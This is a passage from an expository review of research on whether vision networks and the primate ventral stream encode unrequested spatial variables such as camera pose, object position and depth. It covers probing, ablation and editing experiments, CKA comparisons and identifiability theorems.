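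The adapted activity can also be used for simple navigation. Running the linear map in reverse converts a desired movement into a change in the 20 numbers. One can add this change to the current frame's numbers and then search for the real frame whose numbers are closest. With DINOv2, 63% of the frames found this way were roughly within 30 centimetres or 17° of the target, compared with 30% for staying at the current frame. Unlike Ding's edits, this calculation changes nothing inside DINOv2, so it doesn't test what the model uses.

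### Why turning is easier to recover than distance travelled

Chen and colleagues tried 3,328 versions of the adapter on DINOv2. R² was positive for rotation in 88% of them, but for distance travelled in only 27%. A well-tuned adapter recovered both about equally well, but recovering distance depended far more on the settings and the random start.

The reason lies in how pictures change when a camera moves. Near the centre of the image, with a focal length of f pixels,

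shift from turning by a small angle ω ≈ f ω

shift from moving sideways by a distance v ≈ f v / Z

where ω is in radians and Z is the distance to the object. Take f = 500. A turn of 0.02 radians, a little over 1°, shifts a chair two metres away by 10 pixels and the wall behind it by 10 pixels as well. A sideways step of 4 centimetres also shifts the chair by 10 pixels, but it shifts a wall four metres away by only 5. The effect of a turn is therefore much the same in every room, while the effect of a step depends on how the furniture stands.

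Scale is a further obstacle to estimating how far the camera has moved. If everything in a room were twice as large and twice as far away, an 8-centimetre step would produce the same images as a 4-centimetre step in the original room. Only familiarity with the usual size of things, such as chairs and doors, can distinguish the two. This ambiguity doesn't affect the direction of travel.

DINOv2 may have acquired some of that familiarity from its 142 million training images. An adapter on the published model recovered distance with an R² of 0.60, but on copies that Chen and colleagues trained from scratch on one video, the R² was below zero every time.

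### The same training, different results

Chen and colleagues trained 25 of those copies on frames from a 20-minute walk through Amsterdam, varying the training procedure to find out which parts of training produce the camera information.

Two training choices clearly affected whether frames with similar activity also had nearby camera poses. Nearly all the copies had an overlap between 0.35 and 0.42, about the same as the published model. Removing self-distillation, the part of the objective that rewards matching outputs for altered versions of a picture, reduced the overlap to 0.24. Training on batches of 128 images instead of 192 reduced it to 0.15, barely above the overlap for a network with random weights.

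The adapter's R² was far less stable. Four runs with identical settings scored 0.35, 0.21, 0.15 and 0.08, and the best-scoring layer varied between the first and the ninth. With this much variation, we can conclude little from most of the other comparisons. For example, removing one term from the objective gave 0.11, but two unaltered runs scored about as low.

The published model's 0.61 is well above the best copy's 0.47, and Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of data. That is the most likely explanation, though a single walk is also less varied than 142 million assorted images.

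### Is the code linear?

Ding found a linear code for the viewing direction, while Chen and colleagues found that a linear map fails, in some cases for the same model. The two tests have different requirements, so a network can pass one and fail the other.

If a layer carried only a perfect version of Ding's plane, a linear probe could read the camera's direction perfectly, but the layer would fail Chen and colleagues' linear test when the camera covers the full circle. A turn from 0° to 30° changes (cos α, sin α) by (−0.13, 0.50), while a turn from 180° to 210° changes it by the opposite amount, (0.13, −0.50). A weighted sum that outputs 30° for the first change must therefore output −30° for the second, although the camera made the same turn. Over a short arc, the circle is nearly straight, so one linear map would work fairly well. An adapter removes the problem by converting the two numbers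 into an angle before the subtraction.

As Chen and colleagues note, no code can make every camera movement correspond exactly to adding a fixed vector, because the order of rotations in three dimensions matters. Turning left and then tilting up leaves a camera in a different orientation from tilting up and then turning left, whereas adding two vectors gives the same result in either order.

The images probably matter as well. Ding's spheres stay at the same pixels on a nearly empty floor, and the target is a single angle relative to two objects that are always in view. In a real room, what is in view changes as the camera moves, and three of Chen and colleagues' six targets are distances, which pose additional problems. Ding's own scanned objects also suggest that the images matter, since the shared plane disappeared once the objects looked real. Ding read the tokens at the two objects,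 while Chen and colleagues used one list of numbers for the whole frame, usually the CLS token, where details of perspective may be harder to find. Running both tests on the same images would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definition of "linear" and how much from the scenes.

### Models that see several frames at once

DINOv2 and CLIP process each image separately. Segre, Hirschorn and Avidan point out in *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) that the same physical point can therefore get different features in different views. They added layers that let the views exchange information, which made the features more consistent but lowered classification accuracy by a few points. Video models are built to exchange information between frames.

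Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of model in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*. Their probe, a small transformer, used the features of four frames to predict depth, the 3D position of each visible point, and the camera's pose relative to the first frame. The camera score below ranges from 0 to 1 and rises as more pairs of frames have small errors in both rotation and direction of travel, counting errors up to 30°.

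| Features from | Camera score, single objects | Depth error, single objects | Camera score, large scenes | Depth error, large scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one frame at a time | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA, self-supervised on video | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| WAN2.1-14B, a video generator | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Fast3R, trained to reconstruct 3D points | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

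DINOv2 is competitive with V-JEPA on depth, which can be judged from a single frame, but does much worse on where the camera is. WAN2.1, which was never trained on 3D data, nearly matches Fast3R on single objects and beats it on large scenes, though Fast3R's training data did not include those scenes. The values treated as ground truth in this comparison are estimates from another network that saw many more frames.

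Not all video models scored high. An older generator, CogVideoX, scored 0.49 for the camera in large scenes. Further training with 3D objectives raised this to 0.53 but made its 3D points slightly less accurate on single objects. Model size had no consistent effect. The larger WAN2.1 did much better than the smaller one, but the larger CogVideoX did slightly worse.

DINOv2's features may still contain information about the camera despite its low score. The probe's attention layers can compare frames, but with DINOv2 they have to do all of the comparing, and a small probe may not manage it. Chen and colleagues found the opposite ranking on their measure of neighbouring frames, where DINOv2 scored 0.38 and several video models scored 0.15 to 0.25. However, they tested different video models and reduced each frame to a single list of numbers, whereas Huang and colleagues' probe received a full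 map of each frame, which preserves where things are in the picture.

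## Does the network use the variables it carries?

A probe can recover a mug's pose from a layer even if nothing later in the network depends on that pose. Suppose a layer has two units, and the network's score for "mug" is their sum. Unit 1 outputs m + p and unit 2 outputs m − p, where m measures how mug-like the object is, and p is 3 when the handle points right and −3 when it points left. Half the difference between the two units is p, so a linear probe can recover the pose perfectly. But p cancels in the sum, so the score is 2m whichever way the handle points.

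Researchers can test for use by removing a unit, removing a direction, or moving the activity along a direction to a different value. With m = 5, these edits would have the following effects on the two units and the score:

| Edit | Handle right | Handle left |
|---|---|---|
| None | (8, 2), score 10 | (2, 8), score 10 |
| Set unit 1 to zero | (0, 2), score 2 | (0, 8), score 8 |
| Set the pose direction to its average | (5, 5), score 10 | (5, 5), score 10 |
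| Move the pose to its opposite | (2, 8), score 10 | (8, 2), score 10 |

Removing unit 1 lowers the score and makes it depend on pose, because the edit removes half of the mug signal and destroys the cancellation. A researcher who had noticed that unit 1 prefers right-pointing handles might wrongly conclude that the network uses pose to recognise mugs. The other two edits change only the pose, and the score stays at 10.

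In symbols, let h be the layer's activity, h̄ its average over many images, and w a direction of length one. Removing the direction gives

h′ = h − [w · (h − h̄)] w

and moving the activity to a chosen value c along the same direction gives

h′ = h + (c − w · h) w

Any large enough change will disturb a network, so researchers compare each edit with a control edit of equal size. In the example, reversing the pose moves the activity from (8, 2) to (2, 8) and leaves the score at 10. A move of the same length in the perpendicular direction, to (14, 8), raises the score to 22. Since the score is sensitive to changes of this size, the pose edit's lack of effect can't be explained by the edit being too small.

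Two edits can be equal in size by one measure but not by another. The viewing-direction plane that Ding removed from PixArt-α and the random plane used as a control both had two dimensions, but the first held 31% of the variance in the spheres' activity and the second only 0.2%. Removing the random plane was therefore a very weak control. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes control edits for removing whole blocks of a vision network. These edits preserve the size and position of the change but not its relation to what the block computed.

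### Removing units from a classifier and a generator

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They removed units by setting their output to zero, without retraining the rest of the network. For each kind of scene, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one worsened recognition.

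For ski resorts, the four most important units were ones whose active regions matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on others:

| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes (%) | All 365 scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important | 64.0 | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 492 least important | 77.7 | 2.1 |
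| Chance | 50 | 0.27 |

Removing 20 units almost eliminated the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but barely affected its recognition of other scenes. The number of units removed can't explain this, since removing 492 others impaired ski resort recognition much less. The pattern was similar across all scenes, with accuracy falling to 53.0% on average when the 20 most important units were removed.

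The network clearly depends on these units, but Bau and colleagues chose them by how much damage removing them caused. The claim that the network uses snow also depends on how well the label "snow" describes a single unit. Snow is an easier case than pose, and a similar experiment on pose could well find no effect.

In their second experiment, the researchers chose units by the concept each one matched. They used a generative adversarial network trained on photographs of churches. This older type of image generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 generated pictures. The buildings remained, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

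Setting 20 door units to a high value made doors appear on buildings, in a size and style that suited each building. The same edit almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree. The units evidently influence whether a door appears, but later layers also take the surroundings into account.

A related experiment in *GAN Dissection* (2018) removed units that produced visible flaws. Removing 20 of them improved a measure of picture quality from 43.16 to 27.14, where lower is better, while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Some objects were harder to remove. In generated conference rooms, removing the units for chairs made the chairs smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them, perhaps because nearly every conference room in the training photographs had chairs.

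### Moving an object inside a diffusion model

The clearest success in editing a spatial variable comes from Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg's *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023). They studied an early version of Stable Diffusion, which had learned from pictures and captions without depth measurements. They generated 1,000 pictures and kept 617 after discarding unsuitable ones, using 246 to fit linear probes and 371 to test them. One probe predicted which parts of the finished picture belonged to the foreground object, and another predicted the relative depth of each point. Generated scenes have no true depth, so the labels came from two other networks.

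The model generated each picture in 15 denoising steps. Foreground scores below measure overlap with the labelled region, where 1 is perfect, and depth scores measure error:

| Network and step | Foreground overlap | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Trained, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Random weights, step 15 (best layer) | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Both variables became readable early. The probe could outline the foreground object at the second step, when a person would see almost nothing but noise in the partly denoised picture. The network that supplied the depth labels could not estimate depth from these pictures until step 11.

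Chen and colleagues then tried to move the foreground object. They kept the caption and the starting noise the same, shifted the object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted outline. They adjusted activations only in the self-attention layers of the network's second half, and only during the first five steps, then let the model finish the picture without further changes.

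In 1,855 edits, the object in the new picture overlapped the shifted outline with a median score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original picture. A similar experiment shifted the whole depth map and edited all the self-attention layers during the first three steps. The median error between the shifted depth map and that of the new picture was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original picture.

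These comparisons use unedited pictures as the baseline, rather than equally large edits in other directions. Still, an arbitrary edit would be unlikely to move an object to the requested place so often. The depth result is harder to interpret because shifting a depth map sideways mostly tests objects' positions rather than their distances.

The researchers tested distance more directly by adding a second object to the depth map and gradually moving it back. The object appeared in the picture and looked farther away. But they did this for only a few pictures, and they also shrank the object in the map to match perspective, so the edit itself specified part of the result, the object's smaller size.

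### Why could the object move when the camera could not?

Ding's edits of the viewing-direction plane changed the spheres' material and shadows but barely turned the view. One explanation, which Ding favours, is that viewing direction affects the whole scene, while the edited code was local. Ding edited only the spheres' tokens. Whether a patch belongs to the foreground, by contrast, is a fact about that patch. Moving an object required Chen and colleagues to change the activity both where it had been and where it moved to, but their edit covered the whole picture.

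When the edits are made may also matter. Chen and colleagues started from pure noise and found that edits in the later steps could not effectively reposition the object. Ding started with an existing picture and ran it backwards to noise level 800 out of 1,000. Some of the original layout may have survived at that level, and the edits would then have had to override it.

Redundancy is a third possibility, since later blocks partly recovered the direction after Ding's edits. But they may have got it from the unedited floor, so redundancy is hard to separate from Ding's explanation. Editing the floor and background tokens too, starting from pure noise, would help separate the two. If the view still did not turn, the original edit's limited reach would be a much less likely explanation.

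The two experiments also used different generators, so the architecture may have contributed to the difference in results. But the contrast shows that a linear probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the same code can control a picture.

### Information that a model's answers miss

Sometimes a model's mistakes alone show that it is not using information it carries. A vision-language model passes the output of a vision network to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. In October 2026, researchers tested sixteen such models on objects built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks, each pictured from two opposite sides. One task was to count the blocks of each colour. People got all the counts right 93.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the best model.

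The researchers then used 800 other objects to train attention and linear probes on the frozen visual features of two models. The attention probes could weight some image patches more than others, while the linear probes received the average over all patches.

| Source of the answer | Qwen3.5-27B, all counts correct (%) | Gemma4-31B, all counts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 3.0 | 4.0 |
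| Linear probe on averaged features | 21.0 | 15.0 |
| Attention probe on separate patches | 61.7 | 44.7 |

In Qwen3.5-27B, the attention probe did equally well (65.0%) on the features that enter the language model, so the information reached it.

Simpler probes, fitted to about 80 objects at a time, could also estimate the total number of blocks and the number of colours from averaged features, and detect whether any column rose above a given height. They did little or no better than chance at detecting whether an outline was symmetrical or whether the blocks of one colour were connected, and they almost never recovered the exact difference between two objects. These failures are weak evidence that the information was missing, because the same small probes had recovered complete colour counts for at most 3.5% of objects, and the researchers did not retry the other properties with the larger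 training set.

The comparison between probe and model is also slightly unfair, because the probe was trained on 800 objects. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B's language model on the same objects and left its vision network unchanged, its score rose from 3.0% to 68.6%, so the visual features were already good enough.

Even then, the model used the visual features inconsistently. It identified the most common colours correctly for only 35.0% of objects when it answered from the pictures, but for 74.2% when it received its own colour counts as text. It had learned to use the features to count colours but often failed to use them for a question those counts would have settled, so a claim that a network uses a variable has to specify for which output.

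### Unnatural activations and self-repair

An edit can produce activity that no image would. In the mug example, setting unit 1 to zero gives (0, 2), although that unit outputs only 2 or 8 for a normal mug. Using the average instead can cause the same problem. If a layer arranges viewing directions around a circle, their average lies inside the circle, where no view falls.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such departures across a wide range of editing methods. Some can be harmless, but others can activate normally inactive pathways. The edit may then have the predicted effect through a mechanism that the network does not use on real images. Copying activations from another image, as Huang and Chang did with their counting network, keeps each copied part realistic, though the combination may still be unusual.

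Later layers can also hide the effect of a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that later layers in language models partly compensated for the removal of an earlier one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for smaller components, though the compensation was imperfect and noisy. A component can therefore matter in normal operation even if removing it changes the output very little.

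*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether this is repair. In the language models it examined, some later components opposed the earlier one before any edit. Removing the earlier component also weakens that opposition, so the output changes less than expected without any new response to the damage. For vision, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* reports that compensation depends on what the removed block computed, not on the size of the edit. Under either account, seeing no effect after removing one component is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it, and removing several together is a better test.

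### What would demonstrate use?

A convincing experiment on an image generator would start with a specific prediction, for example that moving the pose code by 30° turns the mug in the picture by 30°. Smaller and larger moves should turn the mug correspondingly, without changing anything else about it. The researcher would fit the code on one set of objects and edit others, keep the network's activity within its normal range, and show that equally large moves in other directions do not turn the mug. The researcher would also have to measure the result with something other than the probe that guided the edit, because an edit can produce the intended probe reading just by recolouring the object, as happened with Ding's spheres.

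A network that only names objects doesn't output their pose, so the prediction has to be about the names it gives. If the network uses the angle to interpret the image, giving it the wrong angle should cause particular naming mistakes. For example, it might call a mug with its handle hidden behind it a "cup" if the edited code corresponds to a view in which a handle would be visible. If no such mistakes appear, the researcher should check whether the later layers still carry the edited angle. If they do, the network probably doesn't use the angle for naming. If they have returned to the original angle, the edit hasn't tested whether the network uses it.

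## Why do these variables appear without being asked for?

If a network relies on a variable to do its task, the obvious explanation is that it learned the variable because it was useful. InceptionV1's pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, for example, could have arisen because they helped it recognise dogs. But for most of the variables described so far, nobody has shown that the network uses them, and they could have arisen in other ways.

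The variable may be left over from the image, because nothing in the objective penalises keeping it. The architecture may supply it before any training, as convolution does with position. Or the objective may force the network to recover whatever generated the images, provided that the images are varied enough. These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Readability before training | Effect of more variation in the variable during training |
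|---|---|---|
| Useful step towards the task | lower than after training | easier to read, if the task depends on it |
| Left over | as high as after training, or higher | little change |
| Supplied by the architecture | already high | little change |
| Forced by the objective and varied data | lower than after training | easier to read |

The explanations can also be combined. For example, the architecture might make position readable, and position might then survive because nothing penalizes it.

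### The same images with different targets

In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) kept the images and the architecture fixed and changed only what the network had to predict. They rendered 1.3 million pictures, each with one object at a random position and pose against a random background. The objects came from 548 three-dimensional models in 117 categories, all rescaled so that their longest sides were the same length.

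Separate copies of ResNet-50 then each learned to output one property of the object: its distance (one number), horizontal and vertical position (two numbers), rotation (six numbers, a sine and a cosine for each of three angles) or category (117 scores). Other copies learned several of these properties at once.

Xie and colleagues first compared the networks with recordings from the ventral stream, using a public platform called Brain-Score. For each brain area, the procedure picks the network layer that best predicts the recorded responses, fits a linear map from that layer to the recordings, and tests that map on held-out images. The resulting neural alignment score runs from 0 to 1.

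| Training target | Average over V1, V2, V4 and IT | IT alone |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.238 | 0.246 |
| Distance | 0.399 | 0.472 |
| Position | 0.405 | 0.480 |
| Rotation | 0.403 | 0.460 |
| Category | 0.412 | 0.501 |
| All spatial and category targets | 0.411 | 0.506 |
| 1,000 categories of photographs (ImageNet) | 0.430 | 0.557 |

Training on distance alone, with a single number per image as feedback, produced about 93% of the improvement over random weights that training on category did. The gap is wider in IT, and results on other recordings are more mixed. On five further IT benchmarks, networks trained on spatial targets did significantly worse than category-trained ones on two and better on one. They also matched primate behaviour in categorisation tasks much less closely (0.107 for distance, 0.440 for category), though such tasks favour networks trained on categories.

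Similar scores could mean that the networks had learned similar representations, or that each had learned something different that predicted a different part of the recordings. If they had learned different things, training on several targets together should raise the score. Distance, position and rotation combined reached only 0.405, so Xie and colleagues then compared the networks with each other.

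### Comparing networks with CKA

They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing layers of different networks. Like representational similarity analysis, it compares two tables of similarities between images. Let X and Y hold the activations of two layers for the same images, one image per row, with each unit's average subtracted. The tables are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, where each entry is the dot product of the activations for two images. Linear CKA is

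CKA = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is high when images that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other, and it is 1 for identical layers. Rotating a layer's axes or multiplying all its activations by the same number makes no difference. Stretching one direction does, because directions with more variance count for more.

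Xie and colleagues used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and 2,000 held-out images for this comparison. In the early and middle layers, networks trained on different targets were often at least as similar as networks trained on the same target from different random starts. They diverged in the last few layers, and the ones trained on rotation diverged most.

High CKA in early layers is weak evidence that the networks learned the same things from training. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) compared a network trained to classify small photographs with one trained on random labels and one with random weights. The early layers had fairly high CKA even though their filters looked drastically different. They also retrained a network so that all its layers were highly similar by CKA, and its accuracy fell only from 85.9%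 to 85.5%.

CKA can also miss this kind of variable. Suppose one layer has two independent units, one carrying category with a variance of 9 and the other carrying pose with a variance of 1. A second layer has only the category unit. The CKA between the layers is 81 / (√82 × 9) = 0.99, even though the second layer carries no information about pose. One has to probe for a particular variable to find out what happens to it.

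### Adding variation in a variable that nobody trained on

In their most informative experiment, Xie and colleagues made two less varied versions of their image set, each with as many images as the original. One contained only one category of object. In the other, the camera always pointed at the object's centre, so position hardly varied. They trained networks on the original and less varied sets with the same target, then fitted linear probes for the variable that had been restricted, using images in which all the variables varied.

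Networks trained on distance, position or rotation carried more readable information about category in their intermediate layers if their training images had included many categories. Position also became easier to read from these layers if it had varied during training, whether the target was distance, rotation or category. One might expect variation to have the opposite effect, because a network that has to report distance for lamps, cars and apples alike could learn to ignore category.

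In one exception, variation in position made the last two layers of networks trained on category more invariant to position, although the intermediate layers still improved.

The architecture can't explain the improvement, since it was the same in both conditions, and neither can the idea that the variable is merely left over. For category, Xie and colleagues also compared the networks trained on spatial targets with networks that had random weights, and the trained networks usually did much better. But the probing images were less familiar to the networks trained on reduced sets, which had seen either no off-centre objects or only one category. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how well a network handles new kinds of images. Xie and colleagues leave the size and mechanism of the effect to future work.

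In some cases the unrequested variable is plainly useful. Each object model has its own zero orientation, so a network can't report a rotation without recognising the object to some extent. Distance probably works similarly. All the objects have the same longest side, so a small image usually means a distant object, but it could also be a nearby pencil seen end-on. Information about shape and pose would help tell these apart.

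It is harder to see why a network would need an object's category to report its position, and Xie and colleagues also find this case less intuitive. Category may be a by-product. To locate 117 kinds of object against cluttered backgrounds, the network needs features that respond to many different shapes. A linear probe can use the same features to tell the categories apart, even if the network never works out the category itself.

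### Variety and the last layers

Earlier work suggests the same conclusion as the exception in the last two layers. In *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) varied the number of object-viewpoint combinations a network saw while keeping the number of training images constant. One of their datasets showed five car models from five ranges of angle, giving 25 combinations. They held back some of these for testing and drew the training images from an increasing number of the others.

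As the variety of training combinations grew, accuracy fell somewhat on the familiar combinations, which now had fewer images each, and rose substantially on the held-back ones. Accuracy on the held-back combinations still rose when Madan and colleagues started with the training angles closest to the test views and added ever more distant ones, so the improvement was not simply due to the new training views being closer to the test views.

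They also scored the units in the last convolutional layer. A unit's preferred category is the one that activates it most on average. With â for the unit's average activation to that category and ā for its average activation to the others, its selectivity is

S = (â − ā) / (â + ā)

Its invariance to viewpoint is

I = 1 − (highest − lowest activation to the preferred category across viewpoints)

where activations are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The specialisation score is √(S × I). If a unit's activation to a Ford ranges from 0.8 to 1.0 across the five views, with an average of 0.9, and averages 0.1 for the other cars, then S, I and the specialisation score are all 0.8. For units that prefer a viewpoint, the roles of category and viewpoint are swapped.

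The typical specialisation score rose with the variety of combinations, as did accuracy on the held-back ones. Networks that learned category and viewpoint separately were more specialised than a network that learned both together, and they did much better on new combinations. They kept this advantage even with an eighth as many units. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between specialisation and accuracy is a correlation.

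Viewpoint was a labelled target in these experiments, so they mostly don't concern unprogrammed variables. But the separate network for category never received viewpoint labels, and greater variety made its late units more invariant to viewpoint. Xie and colleagues found the same for position at the end of their category-trained networks. Variation can therefore make a variable easier to read halfway through a network and harder to read near the output. Even when single units are invariant, the whole layer may still carry some viewpoint information, because small changes in many units can add up.

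### Why images alone are not enough

Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, that a network cannot, in general, recover the variables behind its images just by seeing enough of them.

A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose two independent variables, a and b, generate every image, and each follows a bell curve with the same spread. Now define

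u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A program that started from u and v, converted them to a and b, and then drew the picture would produce the same images with the same frequencies, so no number of images could show which pair was actually used to make them.

In this example, a linear probe could still recover a and b from u and v. But rotating each point (a, b) by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre also leaves the distribution unchanged, and a weighted sum of the resulting variables no longer recovers the old ones. Locatello and colleagues showed that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of two or more independent variables. If a network does learn the true variables, the cause must include something besides the images, such as its architecture or objective.

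### How labels and pairs of images can help

Contrastive learning provides extra information through pairs of pictures. The network receives two altered versions of the same picture and learns to give them similar outputs, and to give unrelated pictures different outputs. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under certain assumptions, this training recovers the latent variables up to a linear map.

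In one model of contrastive learning, the latent variables of an image are a point z on a sphere, which may have many dimensions. All points are equally common, and the altered version of the image has a nearby point z′, drawn with probability proportional to exp(κ z·z′), where κ sets how close the two tend to be. A network that minimises the contrastive objective has to reproduce the dot product z·z′ in its outputs. Only rotations and reflections of the sphere preserve all dot products, so the outputs must be the true variables, rotated or reflected, and a linear probe can recover them.

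Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, extended this kind of result to ordinary classification. In their model, each class c has a centre v_c on the sphere, and the images of that class have latent variables scattered around it:

p(z | c) ∝ exp(κ v_c·z)

They also assume that different values of z always produce different images. The argument then takes a few steps, shown here for equally common classes. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that an image belongs to class a rather than class b are

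κ (v_a − v_b)·z

The network computes a score w_c·f(x) for each class from its last hidden layer f(x), so the log odds it assigns are

(w_a − w_b)·f(x)

The usual classification objective, cross-entropy, is lowest when the assigned odds equal the true ones. At the minimum, therefore,

(w_a − w_b)·f(x) = κ (v_a − v_b)·z

for every pair of classes. If there are enough classes and their centres differ in every direction, these equations determine z, and the solution is a weighted sum of the activations. The labels contain only class names, but matching the odds between many classes fixes all the latent variables.

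Reizinger and colleagues tested this on simulated data that matched the assumptions. With 5 latent variables and 100 classes, a linear map from the trained network recovered the variables with a held-out R² of 0.998. R² fell to 0.82 with 20 variables, and to 0.66 with 5 variables but much tighter classes.

They also trained ResNet-18 to classify objects in several sets of mostly rendered images. In one set, the correlation between the object's true and decoded horizontal angle rose from 0.04 when decoded from the pixels to 0.93 when decoded from the network. In another, the correlation for camera elevation rose from 0.15 to 0.79. For simple shapes on a plain background, the correlation for position was already 0.92 when decoded from the pixels. The results for these sets include no comparison with an untrained network, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from training.

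ImageNet-X is a set of photographs with human annotations of properties such as brightness. Linear probes on two trained classifiers predicted most of these properties better than chance, but some, including brightness, could also be predicted from untrained networks or from the pixels.

### Where real images break the assumptions

The requirement that class centres differ in every direction matters most for pose and position. In Xie and colleagues' images, every category appears in random poses, so pose provides no evidence about category. The class centres therefore do not differ along the pose direction, and pose drops out of the equation for the log odds. A perfect classifier could discard pose, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the network to represent it.

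The same applies to the simple shapes, since that dataset pairs every shape with every position. If position can be read from a network trained on those shapes, the theorem doesn't explain why. The theorem is more relevant to ordinary photographs, where aeroplanes often appear high in the picture and cars are usually upright, so position and pose carry some evidence about the class.

Pose is also a problem because an object that keeps turning returns to its starting orientation. Reizinger and colleagues point out that the space of three-dimensional rotations has a different shape from the sphere they assume, and they left periodic variables out of their tests on rendered images. A mug also violates the assumption that different latent values give different images, because turning it slightly changes nothing visible while its handle is hidden.

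The theorems also assume that the latent variables scatter equally in all directions around a class centre or a partner image. But contrastive methods often crop and resize pictures, which greatly changes an object's position and size while barely changing its identity. Xie and colleagues warn that this may destroy the spatial information. Finally, the proofs assume that the network is at the exact minimum of its objective and has as many outputs as there are latent variables. No real classifier meets either condition.

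Some violations of the assumptions matter less than others. When Reizinger and colleagues replaced the assumed scatter with a normal distribution, R² stayed at 0.996, but it fell to 0.85 with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The theorems show that training on labels or pairs can recover unlabelled variables, but they don't predict which ones a given network learns from photographs.

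### Different variables, different explanations

No single explanation fits all the variables in the earlier sections. Architecture explains a good deal about why position appears in convolutional networks. Madan and colleagues found that the final pooling step did not make the positions of handwritten digits harder to classify, even though it was critical for naming digits in new positions. Architecture is also central to the proposed explanation of mirror-symmetric responses.

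Networks seem to learn the camera's movement in real rooms through training, because the adapters in *SeeSE3* recovered it only from trained networks. Head angle in face-recognition networks looks more like information that training had not fully removed, because it faded as training went on.

Xie and colleagues' results are the best evidence that training can improve a network's representation of a variable it wasn't trained to report, but they don't show whether this happens because the variable is useful for the trained task or as a by-product of shared features. Editing the networks' internal representations could help distinguish these explanations. If a network trained on rotation uses the object's identity, then changing the represented identity from one object to another should shift the reported angle by the difference between the two objects' zero orientations. In a network trained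 only on position, the same edit should not change the reported position if category is just a by-product.

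## Does the visual cortex also keep variables that naming does not need?

Neuroscientists long expected the ventral stream to encode what an object is and to discard its position and orientation. In 1983 Mortimer Mishkin, Leslie Ungerleider and Kathleen Macko described two pathways through the visual cortex, one for object vision (the ventral stream) and one for spatial vision (the dorsal stream). On this view the ventral stream doesn't need to keep an object's position, because the dorsal stream can supply it. An influential theory of recognition also supported this expectation. As *Rotation Equivariance in Primate IT Cortex* (2024) summarises it, the neural representations that support recognition are unaffected by any change that preserves an object's identity, such as a rotation.

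The behaviour of single neurons seemed to support this view. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field where a stimulus can make it respond, and these fields get wider along the ventral stream. If a neuron responds to a face almost anywhere near the centre of gaze, we can learn little from its firing about where the face is.

People can recognise a mug and also see which way it is turned, and they can recognise the same turn in an object they have never seen before. Some part of the brain must therefore keep information about orientation, though it need not be the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

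### Position, size and pose in monkey IT

Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016) tested the older view in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*. They rendered 5,760 images of 64 objects in eight categories (animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables). They varied each object's position, size and pose at random, over a narrow range in some images and a wide range in others. They placed each object in front of a randomly chosen photograph, so the background gave no clue to the category.

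They recorded responses to these images in macaque V4 and IT and fitted linear decoders to them, as one fits probes to the layers of a network. For comparison, they fitted decoders to the raw pixels and to a simulated population of V1 neurons.

Decoding was more accurate from IT than from V4 for every property measured, including position, size, pose, perimeter and aspect ratio. The result for position is surprising because position is often considered a low-level feature that early areas handle best. Decoding accuracy in IT reached human levels. The IT population also predicted which of these judgements people find easier or harder better than V4 did.

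IT does not seem to have separate groups of sites for identity and for other variables. Both kinds of information were spread widely, across largely overlapping sites.

The background photographs probably explain much of why IT activity predicts an object's position better than V4 activity does. A V4 neuron responds to a fairly small region, and in a cluttered picture that region may contain edges from the object, the background or both. A weighted sum of such responses can't easily separate the object's edges from the background's. If IT neurons respond more to the object than to the clutter, their activity is a clearer indication of where the object is.

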